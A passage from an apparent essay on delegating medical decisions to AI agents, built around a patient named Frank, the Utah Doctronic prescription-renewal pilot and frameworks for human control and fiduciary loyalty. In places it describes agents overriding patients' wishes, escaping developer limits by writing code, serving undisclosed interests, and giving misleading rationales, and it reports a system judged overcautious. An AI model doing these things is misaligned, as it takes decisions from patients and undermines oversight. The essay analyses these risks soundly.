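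The Council of Europe's *Emergent challenges in the doctor-patient relationship* supports the first premise. It describes the case for AI in medicine as "straightforward" when measured only by costs and benefits, but argues that these measures can miss the "non-mechanical dimensions of care". Ideally, a doctor's knowledge of the patient's history and circumstances guides the treatment. The page describes its picture of an expert doctor and a vulnerable patient as an ideal that doesn't reflect the newer model of the "empowered patient", but argues that even well-informed patients are vulnerable when they are ill.

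*Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that a doctor who lets an unexplained program decide can't tell the patient why some treatments are on offer and others aren't, so the patient loses much of her informed choice. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* includes a rebuttal in its review of the debate, which is that informed consent has never required patients to know how a treatment works, only its risks and benefits. That seems right for a pill but less convincing for a whole treatment plan, because the reasons for choosing one plan over another include somebody's view of what matters to the patient.

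The most relevant recent evidence comes from advance care planning, in which people record their wishes about treatment in case they later become unable to decide. *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (Sim and Choo, 2026) draws on a study in which people tried prototypes of AI agents that would later represent their values. Participants asked whether the agent would make "their decision or the right decision". They were wary of systems that seemed to refine or reinterpret what they had said, and preferred ones with a clearly limited scope.

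Better software doesn't remove the risk that an agent will take a decision away from a patient, and may even increase it. A clumsy agent might misreport her wishes, but a very capable one might override them because it predicts, perhaps correctly, that she would be better off with something else. If she wanted to make the decision herself, she has still lost that, and greater accuracy can't replace it.

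Sim and Choo recommend what they call bounded agency for morally subjective decisions. They suggest agents that only advise, or that pass difficult cases to a person, with an explicit statement of who decides. Their short workshop paper draws on their own earlier studies and reports what people said about prototypes and AI suggestions. It doesn't show that patients with bounded agents fare better. They also found benefits from delegation. A carefully limited agent could relieve relatives of some of the burden of guessing what a patient would have wanted, and volunteers giving emotional support welcomed optional prompts from software.

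A critic could add that patients often want less of this relationship, and that few would miss spending an afternoon on the phone to a hospital's booking office. Software can also start a useful conversation, as it did when the hospital's agent asked Frank why he wanted Healthcare Centre C. The argument hardly applies to bargaining with an insurer, since most patients have no caring relationship with their insurer to lose. The argument is strongest for decisions that a patient would talk over with her doctor or family.

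### An argument from risk

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI company Hugging Face, reach a similar conclusion in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* without relying on dignity or consciousness. They argue that the more control people give up to an agent, the more can go wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues rank agents by how much of a program's operation the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model picks between paths, chooses which tools to use and how, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, which they call a fully autonomous agent, the model writes and runs new code. They then examine how more autonomy affects each of 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety.

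"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" finds mixed results for some values. For instance, more autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient. But the risks to safety, security and privacy grow with autonomy. Small errors can compound over a long chain of steps, and actions that are harmless one at a time can do harm together. An agent that can write its own code may also get around limits its developers set. The paper finds no clear benefit in full autonomy to offset these risks, and recommends semi-autonomous agents that people keep some control over.

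Their closing example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example is good evidence for an independent check but weaker evidence that the check must always be human, since a second program could in principle compare warning systems too.

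Mitchell and colleagues based their analysis on research, product descriptions and news reports, and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Their scale also fits medical negotiation poorly, because it ranks agents by technique and not by what is at stake. An agent that writes a few lines of code to sort hospital prices would rank at the top level, one above an agent that uses an ordinary booking tool to give up a patient's rehabilitation bed, although the second agent could do the patient far more harm.

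Because the argument depends on risk, it should also weaken if agents become safer. Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless say that people should always keep some control, even over a future AI with general human-level abilities. Their list of risks supports caution about the agents they studied, but the claim that people should always keep some control needs further support, such as the arguments about respect or authorship.

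### Which of Frank's decisions to reserve

The view leaves the agent plenty to do in Frank's case, such as collecting prices, looking for free beds and booking the chest X-ray. His doctors already want the X-ray, Frank has no objection, and anyone can cancel the appointment. Whether the X-ray from three days earlier is good enough is a medical question but hardly a moral one. If software could answer it reliably, none of these arguments would require a person to answer it.

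Moving Frank out of hospital is different, because it trades a saving against a possible risk of infection. On this view, he should make that choice himself however good the software is, and approving a single plan that the agent picked would not be enough.

If Frank wanted to stay on the ward and the insurer refused to pay for it, the respect argument would apply too. He could expect a person at the insurer to understand his case, explain the refusal and be able to change it. The argument would not apply if he preferred the cheaper bed, because nobody would have refused him anything.

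This view is hardest to defend when Frank doesn't want to decide, and tells the agent to pick whatever is cheapest and leave him alone. The argument from reasons would still count against letting the agent decide, since Frank's permission doesn't give software the right reasons. But respect is owed to Frank, so he can presumably waive it, and forcing him to choose would itself go against his wishes. It seems more reasonable to let him delegate the move once someone has made sure he knows about the risk of infection, and to let him change his mind until the ambulance comes.

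## The case for delegating whenever the agent decides better

Frank might let the agent choose his bed because he can't be bothered to. On the second of the three views about delegation, a better reason is that the agent may choose better than he would. If so, he loses health or money when he keeps the decision, or when a doctor or an insurer's clerk keeps it on his behalf.

### Competence as something to test

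Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, argued that how well a computer decides is an empirical question, as it is with a person. He distinguished the ability to make a decision from the authority to make it. Many people may be able to make a president's decisions, but only the president has the authority. Delegating a decision to a computer gives it the authority, and Moor thought people should first ask for evidence of its ability.

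Moor described two kinds of evidence that someone decides well, a record of past decisions and the reasons given for them. If someone who bets on horses keeps picking winners, the record is enough, and it hardly matters that he can't explain how he does it. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were correct, so a critic has to look at the reasons for each one. Moor's medical example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It had more than 200 rules and could explain how it reached a conclusion. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases. Reasons are weaker evidence now than they were for MYCIN, because a language model can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

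Weizenbaum objected that computers would always decide on grounds that no human should accept, because they are outsiders to human life. Moor replied that an informed outsider can be competent. A computer never gets a bacterial infection, but it may be good at deciding how to treat one.

Moor also rejected three plausible rules. The first was that computers should never make decisions that people want to make, which he thought too strict if a computer's diagnoses would save many lives. The second was that computers should never make decisions that people make better. He would accept somewhat less competent decisions to spare people very dull or dangerous work. The third was that people should always be able to override the computer. He imagined computer-driven cars that had far fewer accidents, except when passengers took over, and concluded that it might be better to stop passengers from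 doing so.

That conclusion doesn't carry over easily to Frank's case. Nobody has time to check an override in traffic, but a doctor who wants to cancel Frank's transfer can usually explain why before the ambulance arrives. Someone would also need to show that doctors' overrides do more harm than good, as probation officers' overrides did in the research Huq cites.

### The exception for goals and values

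The only decisions Moor would never give to computers are those about people's basic goals and values, such as promoting life and reducing suffering, and the priorities among them. People judge all other decisions by these goals and values, so if a computer changed them, people would have nothing left to judge it by.

Moor thought this exception would seldom limit delegation, because people rarely change their basic goals. But medical decisions constantly involve priorities among goals. Frank's weight on cost, w, reflects how he prioritizes saving money against avoiding infection. If the exception covers w, the agent can't choose his bed until he has set w, however good the agent is at everything else. If the exception covers only broad goals such as health, the agent may choose w itself, but then it is unclear what "deciding better" means, because which bed is better depends on w, and nobody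 has set it.

So the view that authority should go to the better decider depends on people having already made some decisions. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that people can reserve even those decisions for themselves, because values are intertwined with the way computers make decisions. Utah's prescription experiment contains a good example of this.

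### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

In January 2026 a company called Doctronic began using an AI system to renew prescriptions in Utah, under a temporary waiver of rules that reserve this job for licensed professionals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

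The patient proves who she is and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national prescription database and asks her about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

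The system may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company also left out all injectables (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). The original list of about 190 medicines still included antidepressants, contraceptives, ibuprofen and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Alan Smith, chair of Utah's medical board, pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). Several medicines have since been removed from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

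Doctors withdraw from the process in three phases. They review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone. From then on they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The agreement lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no threshold for moving to the next phase.

Two later pilots in Utah do have pass marks. In one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, a company called Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. For the other, Nolla Health announced in October 2026 that the state had authorized its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, as ABC News reported in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

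| Company | Doctors review before issue | Doctors review after issue | Later sampling | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure set |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random, monthly | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients, by two doctors | Up to 500 patients | 10% a month | 95% agreement and no serious adverse events |

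### What the first results can show

The state published five months of Doctronic's results in May. Out of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewing 72 and referred 28 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 renewals, or 91 per cent, and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 6 or so. A second doctor reviewed those and agreed with the system on about 4. Doctors thought about 19 of the 28 referred cases needed a doctor and about 9 didn't.

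Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises the agreement rate from 91 to 97 per cent. This count is generous because the second doctors looked at cases where the first had doubts, so their opinions could only raise the figure. Judged by the standards of the two later pilots, Doctronic would meet Nolla's pass mark only at 97 per cent and miss Legion's at either figure, assuming that all three companies count agreement in the same way. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent review.

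The American College of Physicians objected in a letter about the pilot that agreement rates alone don't show that the system is safe to use independently. A doctor who reads only what the system collected may well agree with it and miss the same ulcer.

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported that nobody had told the office of any serious safety incident, that the office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, and that outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately. The lack of reported incidents is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how safe the system would be on its own, since a doctor had to authorize every renewal. The first phase also had only 250 patients. Even if none of them came to serious harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as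 about 1 in 80 at the 95 per cent confidence level.

In April, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They wrote that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that the board had learned of the pilot only after it went live. Officials refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That justifies the first phase, but the board was mainly worried about what happens once doctors no longer review every renewal. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, so it had tested only software whose decisions need a doctor's approval.

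Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so its system should be compared with what doctors actually do, not with the careful reassessment the board describes. A system that asks every patient about side effects could be safer than a busy doctor who asks none, even if it is worse than a doctor at his best. But Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, warns in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* that patients who skip a visit to the doctor lose a chance to get preventive care. Those patients can be worse off overall even if the system is better at renewals.

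Doctors judged the system "overly cautious" in 31 per cent of the cases it passed on, and Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning it involves a value judgement of the kind that Johnson has in mind. Let p be the system's estimate of the probability that a renewal is unsafe, H the harm of an unsafe renewal, and D the harm of delaying a safe one. Renewing has the lower expected harm when pH is less than (1 − p)D, which means when p is below D/(D + H). If an unsafe renewal is 19 times as bad as a needless delay, the system should renew whenever p is below 5 per cent. If it is 9 times as bad, the limit rises to 10 per cent. More data can improve the estimate of p, but somebody still has to choose the ratio of H to D. Doctronic has a stake in this choice, because approving more renewals makes its product more useful. The state's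 office welcomed the caution and wrote that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it, TechTarget reported in *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

### The unfairness of inconsistent decisions

The second doctors in Utah mostly disagreed with the first doctors' requests for more information. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck that officials prepared for the medical board, reports more generally that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. If that rate of agreement is the 91 per cent figure, the decision on about one renewal in eleven depended on which doctor read the file.

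Supporters of delegation regard this variation as unfair in itself. Suppose two patients with the same illness and history ask for the same drug. One gets it at once, and the other has to take a day off work for a blood test because her request went to a stricter doctor. Each doctor's decision may be defensible, but the second patient can still complain that she was treated worse for no reason to do with her. A program that applies one standard to both would remove her complaint. Huq's sentencing example has the same structure, with much higher stakes.

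This argument needs evidence that software is more consistent than people. The models that Chandak and colleagues tested mostly gave stable answers, but in Boresta and colleagues' experiment the order of the options affected the smaller model's choices. If a patient's bed depends on the order of a list, the patient can object for the same reason as if it depended on who was working that day.

In a company paper, Doctronic's scientists compared its system's conclusions with those of board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The leading diagnosis matched in 81 per cent of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2 per cent. Experts who reviewed the mismatched diagnoses judged the system's performance better in 36.1 per cent of them, or roughly 34 cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that no independent reviewer had assessed the paper.

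The study is better evidence that the system is competent than that it is consistent. It compared the system with only one clinician per case, so it can't show how much clinicians differ from one another or whether the system would give the same answer twice. Oddly, the treatments almost always matched even though nearly a fifth of the diagnoses didn't. Many minor illnesses may call for the same treatment, which would make the correct diagnosis matter less than usual, or the study may have defined a match loosely.

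Even perfect consistency has a drawback, because any mistake is repeated in every similar case. If one discharge planner in five would wrongly refuse Frank a bed, he has a good chance of getting it, and he can ask for another planner if he doesn't. If the hospital's software wrongly refuses him, it will refuse every patient like him, and asking again won't help. Doctors may also decide differently because one of them noticed something that isn't in the file, such as that the patient seemed confused on the phone. Human inconsistency is therefore a good reason to delegate where the relevant facts are on record and the standard is sound, but a weaker reason where a mistake in the standard would go unnoticed.

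### Appeals that nobody files

Another disadvantage of leaving decisions to people is that they may never make them. The clearest example is the decision to appeal against an insurer's refusal. KFF found that in 2023 and 2024 patients and their doctors appealed only about 12 per cent of refused requests under Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own Medicare coverage. Insurers wholly or partly overturned 81 to 82 per cent of the refusals that were appealed.

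Of every 1,000 refusals, patients appeal 120 and win about 98. That success rate of about four in five doesn't show how many refusals are wrong overall, because nobody knows what would have happened to the other 880 on appeal. If all 880 were sound, the overturn rate for the full 1,000 would be about 10 per cent, and if none were, it would be about 98 per cent. People probably appeal when they have a strong case or a doctor willing to help, so the cases they leave alone are likely to be weaker on average. An insurer may also reverse a refusal because the doctor has sent in a missing test result, so the refusal may have been reasonable when the insurer made it. But some patients with excellent cases never appeal because they are too ill or don't know they can.

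The argument for delegation holds even if the 880 unappealed cases are much weaker than the appealed ones. If only 20 per cent of them would succeed, an agent that drafted an appeal against every refusal could help 176 more patients get care, in addition to the 98 who win it now, with little effort from the patients. The overall success rate would fall from 82 per cent to about 27 per cent because the agent would bring weaker cases, but the number of patients who got their care would almost triple. The success rate alone would therefore be a misleading measure of the agent's performance.

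Filing an appeal, which some patients already do with AI's help, is also among the safest things to delegate. An appeal commits the patient to nothing, she can withdraw it, and she is usually no worse off if it fails. Software that drafts the letter and asks her to approve it would provide most of the benefit, though probably not for patients too ill to open the message. The same reasoning applies to disputing a hospital bill, as long as the agent only challenges charges and can't agree to a payment.

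Wrongly reversed refusals impose costs on others, as Huq pointed out, and insurers would have to read many more letters. But at present the money saved by not hearing appeals comes partly from people who were entitled to care and gave up, which seems a bad way to ration care.

Doctronic makes a similar argument about medicines. Pavelle says that 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States result from people not taking their medication, and that friction in getting prescriptions accounts for about 30 per cent of the problem. Faster renewals wouldn't eliminate that whole share, because his examples of friction include patients who can't afford the medicine. The proposal's point about access is more persuasive. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, so without the software some patients may wait a long time for a renewal or not get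 one.

### Sparing people a tragic choice

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) gives a reason to delegate that doesn't depend on the machine deciding better. Some choices are tragic because important values conflict and every option wrongs or fails somebody. If a rehabilitation centre has one free bed and two patients who need it equally, whoever chooses between them may feel guilty for a long time, although no better choice was available.

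Danaher thinks each of the ways people cope with tragic choices has drawbacks. They can persuade themselves that the choice wasn't really tragic, which is dishonest. They can make the choice and live with it, which is hard on them. Or they can hand it to someone else, which only moves the burden. A machine can make the decision without suffering for it, but this leaves a responsibility gap, meaning a harm that seems to call for blame although no person can fairly be blamed. Danaher thinks some of these gaps are worth having, while most writers treat them as a problem to solve.

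One reply is that somebody ought to feel the burden. The patient who loses the bed has lost something important, and a person who feels bad about that is more likely to apologise, look for a bed elsewhere and complain to the management that one bed isn't enough. If software makes the choice every week and nobody feels bad, the shortage may come to seem normal. This is a serious worry, but addressing it doesn't require the discharge planner to feel guilty. A hospital could require its managers to read a monthly account of every patient the software turned away, and could still send a person to explain the decision and help find another place. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, Danaher focuses more on moral responsibility than on legal liability. The hospital can keep its legal duties even if the planner is relieved of guilt.

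Danaher's argument also covers fewer cases than a hospital might want. Frank's choice between the ward and the aged-care centre is difficult but not tragic, because he can pick the one he prefers without wronging anyone. If a hospital caused a shortage by closing beds, it is partly to blame and shouldn't be able to use software to make the result look unavoidable. And if Moor is right that people must set the priorities among values, someone still has to write the rule that ranks the two patients. That person also faces the tragic choice, though only once and without knowing who the patients are.

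## The case for delegating on conditions of human control and loyalty

If somebody has to write the rules that a program applies, Frank may care less about whether a person or a program picks his bed than about who wrote the rules, whether he can change them and whose interests they serve. On the third view, whether a delegation is acceptable depends on conditions like these. Philosophers and clinicians have mostly asked what keeps people in control of an agent, while lawyers and computer scientists have asked what keeps an agent loyal to the person it represents.

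### Tracking and tracing

Governments and campaigners debating autonomous weapons widely agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" of them, but nobody had a detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, based one on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility for ordinary actions. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to good reasons for acting differently and was her own. A man whose agoraphobia stops him from going outside to help an injured stranger fails the first condition, because he sees the reason to help but can't respond to it. Someone who acts after brainwashing may meet the first condition but fails the second, because the reasons they respond to are somebody else's.

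Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions, both of which a system must meet:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, it would behave differently.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

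A system can have a good record while relying on the wrong features. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it failed when shown a husky in the snow. A discharge agent could have the same fault if most of the frail patients in its records had arrived by ambulance and it learned to treat ambulance arrival as the sign of frailty. It would look reliable on similar cases, but it might wrongly discharge a frail patient whose daughter had driven her to the hospital.

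Tracing requires one person to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use, so having somebody to blame is not enough. In the military example, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets the condition, which leaves a responsibility gap. A similar gap could arise in a hospital where the developer knows that the agent ignores infection but the nurses assume that it doesn't.

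An approval button can't close a gap like that. Suppose a discharge nurse sees a plan to send Frank to the aged-care centre for $9,000 and presses "approve". Tracking fails because infection risk isn't on the agent's list, so his diabetes couldn't have changed the choice of bed. Tracing fails too, because the nurse doesn't know what is on the list and the developer assumes that she checks whatever isn't. Even an alert nurse would struggle to catch the problem because the screen doesn't show her what is missing.

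Suppose another program books Frank's blood test at three in the morning, when nobody is watching. The hospital's head of diabetes care wrote the program's rules with the developer, tested it on old cases, and knows it can't read scanned letters. She has agreed to answer for what it books. If Frank's glucose readings get worse, the program brings the test forward, and if something doesn't fit the rules, it stops and pages the ward. This program plausibly meets both conditions, although nobody approves the booking.

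Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control a system from a distance in this way, though they doubted that the weapons and commanders of 2018 were capable enough. They also note that people can keep control of a limited system by simplifying its surroundings, for example by giving automated cars separate lanes so that they never encounter cyclists. A hospital could similarly let its agent choose only among recovery places that a clinician has inspected.

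### A cancer program with an unused switch

The breast cancer team at the Royal Free Hospital in London used a program called MATE in its meetings about each patient. MATE summarised the patient's data on a screen and helped with most decisions, from diagnosis to treatment. The team made every decision itself. But John Fox, whose colleagues developed MATE, wrote in the magazine ERCIM News that any of those decisions, or the whole system, could run unsupervised with little more than the "flick of a switch".

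Fox expected hospitals to want to let software plan care autonomously. Planning meetings take up many hours of highly paid people's time, and the pressure to save that money would grow if evidence emerged that software could plan care safely without them. He compared this with the automatic landing of aircraft, which people once thought outrageous and now take for granted.

In a later paper, *From decision support systems to autonomous agents*, Fox and Khan reported that the team had used the system routinely for about four years and was following clinical guidelines more closely. This result is encouraging, but it concerns the software and the team working together.

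Flicking the switch could end meaningful human control even though MATE's medical knowledge would stay the same. A surgeon who knows that a patient dreads another operation can say so at the meeting. Without the meeting, that reason affects the treatment only if MATE can record and use it. The people who understood the system and answered for the decisions would also no longer take part.

Fox thought that autonomous systems would need principles beyond the usual four of medical ethics, and gave three examples. Personalisation means that the system accommodates the user's goals and preferences. Accountability, in his sense, means that it can give an understandable reason for every recommendation. This is narrower than holding an identified person to account, and Fox and Khan later called it justifiability. Controllability means that the user can change the system's assumptions and goals, and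 that the system then adapts safely. If Frank develops a fever, or his sister offers to pay for the ward, he needs the agent to rework the plan, so a stop button isn't enough.

Designers can drop these principles even when they would be easy to keep. Fox and Khan describe a symptom checker on the NHS website, written in the same language as the cancer system, that could have shown patients the reasons for its advice. Its designers apparently decided that patients didn't need them. Fox and Khan could see why, since many people with a sore throat don't want a detailed argument. But without those reasons, a patient who disagrees with the advice can't challenge the reasoning behind it.

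### Six interventions for medical agents

*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) begins where Fox ends, with agents that make clinical decisions under little or no live supervision. It describes a hypothetical 67-year-old with metastatic pancreatic cancer who has exhausted two lines of treatment and wants a third whatever the odds. If the agent recommends palliative care, it goes against the patient's clear wish, but the side effects of a third treatment may hasten the patient's death.

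Half of their proposals resemble Fox's principles:

- Each patient has a preference profile, drawn from advance directives and questionnaires about values, which the agent updates as things change.
- An "ethical reasoning module" reviews the agent's decisions and keeps a record of the trade-offs.
- A clinician, the patient or the patient's proxy can question or reject any decision, and the system records who did so. The agent must bring in a person when an action is high-risk or irreversible.

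Institutions would do the rest. Hospital ethics committees would get tools and training to review agents' decisions, an international consortium would maintain a public collection of test dilemmas, and regulators would authorise supervised trials for a limited time, much as Utah has done.

These additions help with tracing because they give particular people the job of understanding the agent. The reasoning module is less convincing because its records could contain misleading justifications. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also points out this risk.

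The override rule also largely determines what happens in the hard cases. Another round of chemotherapy for a dying patient is high-risk and irreversible, so the agent would have to call in a person. That is probably right, but it means the six interventions leave the hardest decisions with people and mainly improve how agents handle the rest. Bisson and colleagues present the interventions as a proposal and have not tested whether patients do better under them.

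### Why control is not enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track, which might be those of its users, designers or managers, or of the legislators who regulate it. They also say that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals. If a hospital manager who fully understood the agent that quoted Frank $16,300 had told it to offer the hospital's own ward first, the agent would pass both tests, even though the manager wasn't working for Frank. None of the six interventions would necessarily have helped him, since none requires anyone to disclose who profits from the agent's choices.

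People have long used representatives who know more than they do. Under the law of agency, which governs such relationships, an agent's authorised acts bind the person represented, called the principal, and the agent owes the principal loyalty. Lawyers call someone with such duties a fiduciary. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that most work applying these ideas to AI relies on the common law and leaves out civil, religious and customary law.

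*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses agency law to identify problems that can arise with software agents. An agent may have information that its principal lacks, as the hospital's agent had about Healthcare Centre A. The limits of its authority may be unclear. It may fail to act in its principal's best interests or pass work on to other agents. The usual remedies for human agents may not work on software, because a bonus may not change how a program pursues its goals, a supervisor may not be able to keep up with it, and it is unclear how anyone could penalise it.

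American law doesn't currently treat a program as an agent. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of the law that Kolt cites, calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), therefore proposes putting the duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, since software has no assets to pay damages with. A company would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence its agent, and it couldn't let the agent steer users towards its own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests. It could use their data only for the task unless they agreed to more, and it would need their consent before certain high-stakes actions.

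*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) describes the duty similarly, saying that developers shouldn't let their interest in engagement, retention or revenue override users' welfare. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes how a company could breach this duty by giving the agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's. A secret instruction to favour a partner's care home would be a breach if the agent claimed to represent Frank.

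The hospital's agent made no such claim, and its principal was the hospital. A duty of loyalty would therefore have helped Frank only if he had had his own agent or if the hospital had also accepted a duty to him.

Loyalty also needs limits. If Frank's agent exaggerated his frailty to get him a bed ahead of someone in greater need, it would serve him but wrong the other patient. For this reason, Kolt argues that agents should respect wider interests as well as their users' own.

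### Authority that a hospital can check

A loyal company can still make an agent that exceeds its authority. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, an agent now typically uses login details its user has shared, so a hospital can't tell whether the patient or her agent is using its website, or what she has allowed the agent to do.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending the protocols that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another. In Frank's case it would work like this:

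1. Frank proves who he is to an identity provider and registers his agent there.
2. He signs a delegation token, a digital document that names him and the agent and can set out what the agent may do. It also has an expiry date or a way for others to check whether he has cancelled it.
3. The agent shows the token when it contacts the hospital.
4. The hospital's system checks the token and refuses any request that it doesn't cover.

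The hospital enforces the limit, so it still holds if somebody tricks the agent or the agent misreads its instructions. South and colleagues don't trust plain-language instructions alone to limit the agent, because a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different places. They suggest that a language model translate the user's wishes into precise permissions, which the user then checks.

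A token can also show others what an agent can't do. In one example, a doctor's text-only agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials and makes a diagnosis without the video assessment, which it can't process. It adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent's credentials had included this limitation, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

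Tomašev and colleagues propose varying an agent's permissions with the stakes. An agent could have standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, it would get permission for one task at a time, with a person's approval where appropriate. An agent that hires another agent could pass on only the authority needed for that part of the job. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either take full liability for whatever the agents below it do or stop and ask its user for new authority. When a software agent takes liability, a company has to bear it.

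Payment systems already use signed permissions. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol that ties the user's authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction. It also proposes checking each action against both a per-transaction limit and a total limit. Without the total limit, an agent allowed to spend $300 at a time could spend $3,000 in ten bookings. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) sets out a similar credential that expires automatically and that the user can revoke early if the agent misbehaves.

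None of this ensures that the agent chooses well. A token can prove that Frank allowed his agent to book a bed from an approved list, but the agent could book the worst bed on the list without exceeding its authority.

### A mandate for Frank's agent

Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, recommends putting the terms in two documents, a contract that sets out the company's duties and a file in which the user lists spending limits, exclusions, preferences and how much the agent may do unasked. The main terms for Frank's own agent could look like this.

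The agent may do these things without asking:

- collect prices, look for free beds and request his earlier test results
- book, move or cancel tests that his doctor has ordered, up to $300 each and $600 in total, if this doesn't delay the operation
- hold one recovery bed at a time, if he can cancel it free of charge
- appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay

It must ask Frank before it does any of these:

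- agrees to an operation, a surgeon or a date
- accepts a recovery bed or gives one up
- accepts a bill or a settlement
- sends his records to anyone who isn't treating him
- hires another agent

It may never trade away any of these, whatever the saving:

- blood glucose monitoring, or anything else that his surgeon has marked as essential
- his right to appeal, or to change his mind before the transfer
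- his medical data in return for a discount
- the truth about his condition

The company must tell Frank about any money it receives from hospitals, care homes or insurers, and may not let it affect the ranking. It logs which options the agent rejected and why, and names an employee who is accountable for mistakes. The agent's authority ends after 30 days, or earlier if Frank cancels it. The agent never treats silence as consent, so if Frank doesn't reply, it holds the bed for as long as it can and phones his sister.

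Under this mandate, the agent could have cancelled the unnecessary chest X-ray on its own. For the bed, it would have had to show Frank the $16,000 package and the $9,000 alternative together. Any plan that omits something on the surgeon's list of essentials is ruled out, as if it scored minus infinity, and Frank chooses among the rest.

The agent may hold only one bed, because reserving five to keep Frank's options open would leave four empty that other patients could use. The weak point is the surgeon's list, since the agent can't be relied on to raise infection control if the surgeon forgets to mark it as essential. It is harder to know whether an agent could work out what Frank would care about than whether it can follow a list.

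### Whether the conditions make agents too slow

Critics can object that an agent which keeps asking for permission is hardly worth having. Suppose arranging Frank's care takes 40 steps, done one after another, and he takes three hours on average to answer a message. If the agent asks about every step, waiting for his answers takes 120 hours, or five days, and the bed may be gone by then. If it asks about only three steps, the wait is nine hours.

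Supporters of the middle view mostly accept this. Genasci Smith and colleagues reject a blanket approval requirement because it would defeat the purpose of having an agent. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who get too many requests grant them without looking, and Tomašev and colleagues expect human overseers to do the same. A short list of questions may therefore protect Frank better than a long one, though somebody has to choose the questions. South and colleagues admit that software can err by asking too often or by letting something critical through.

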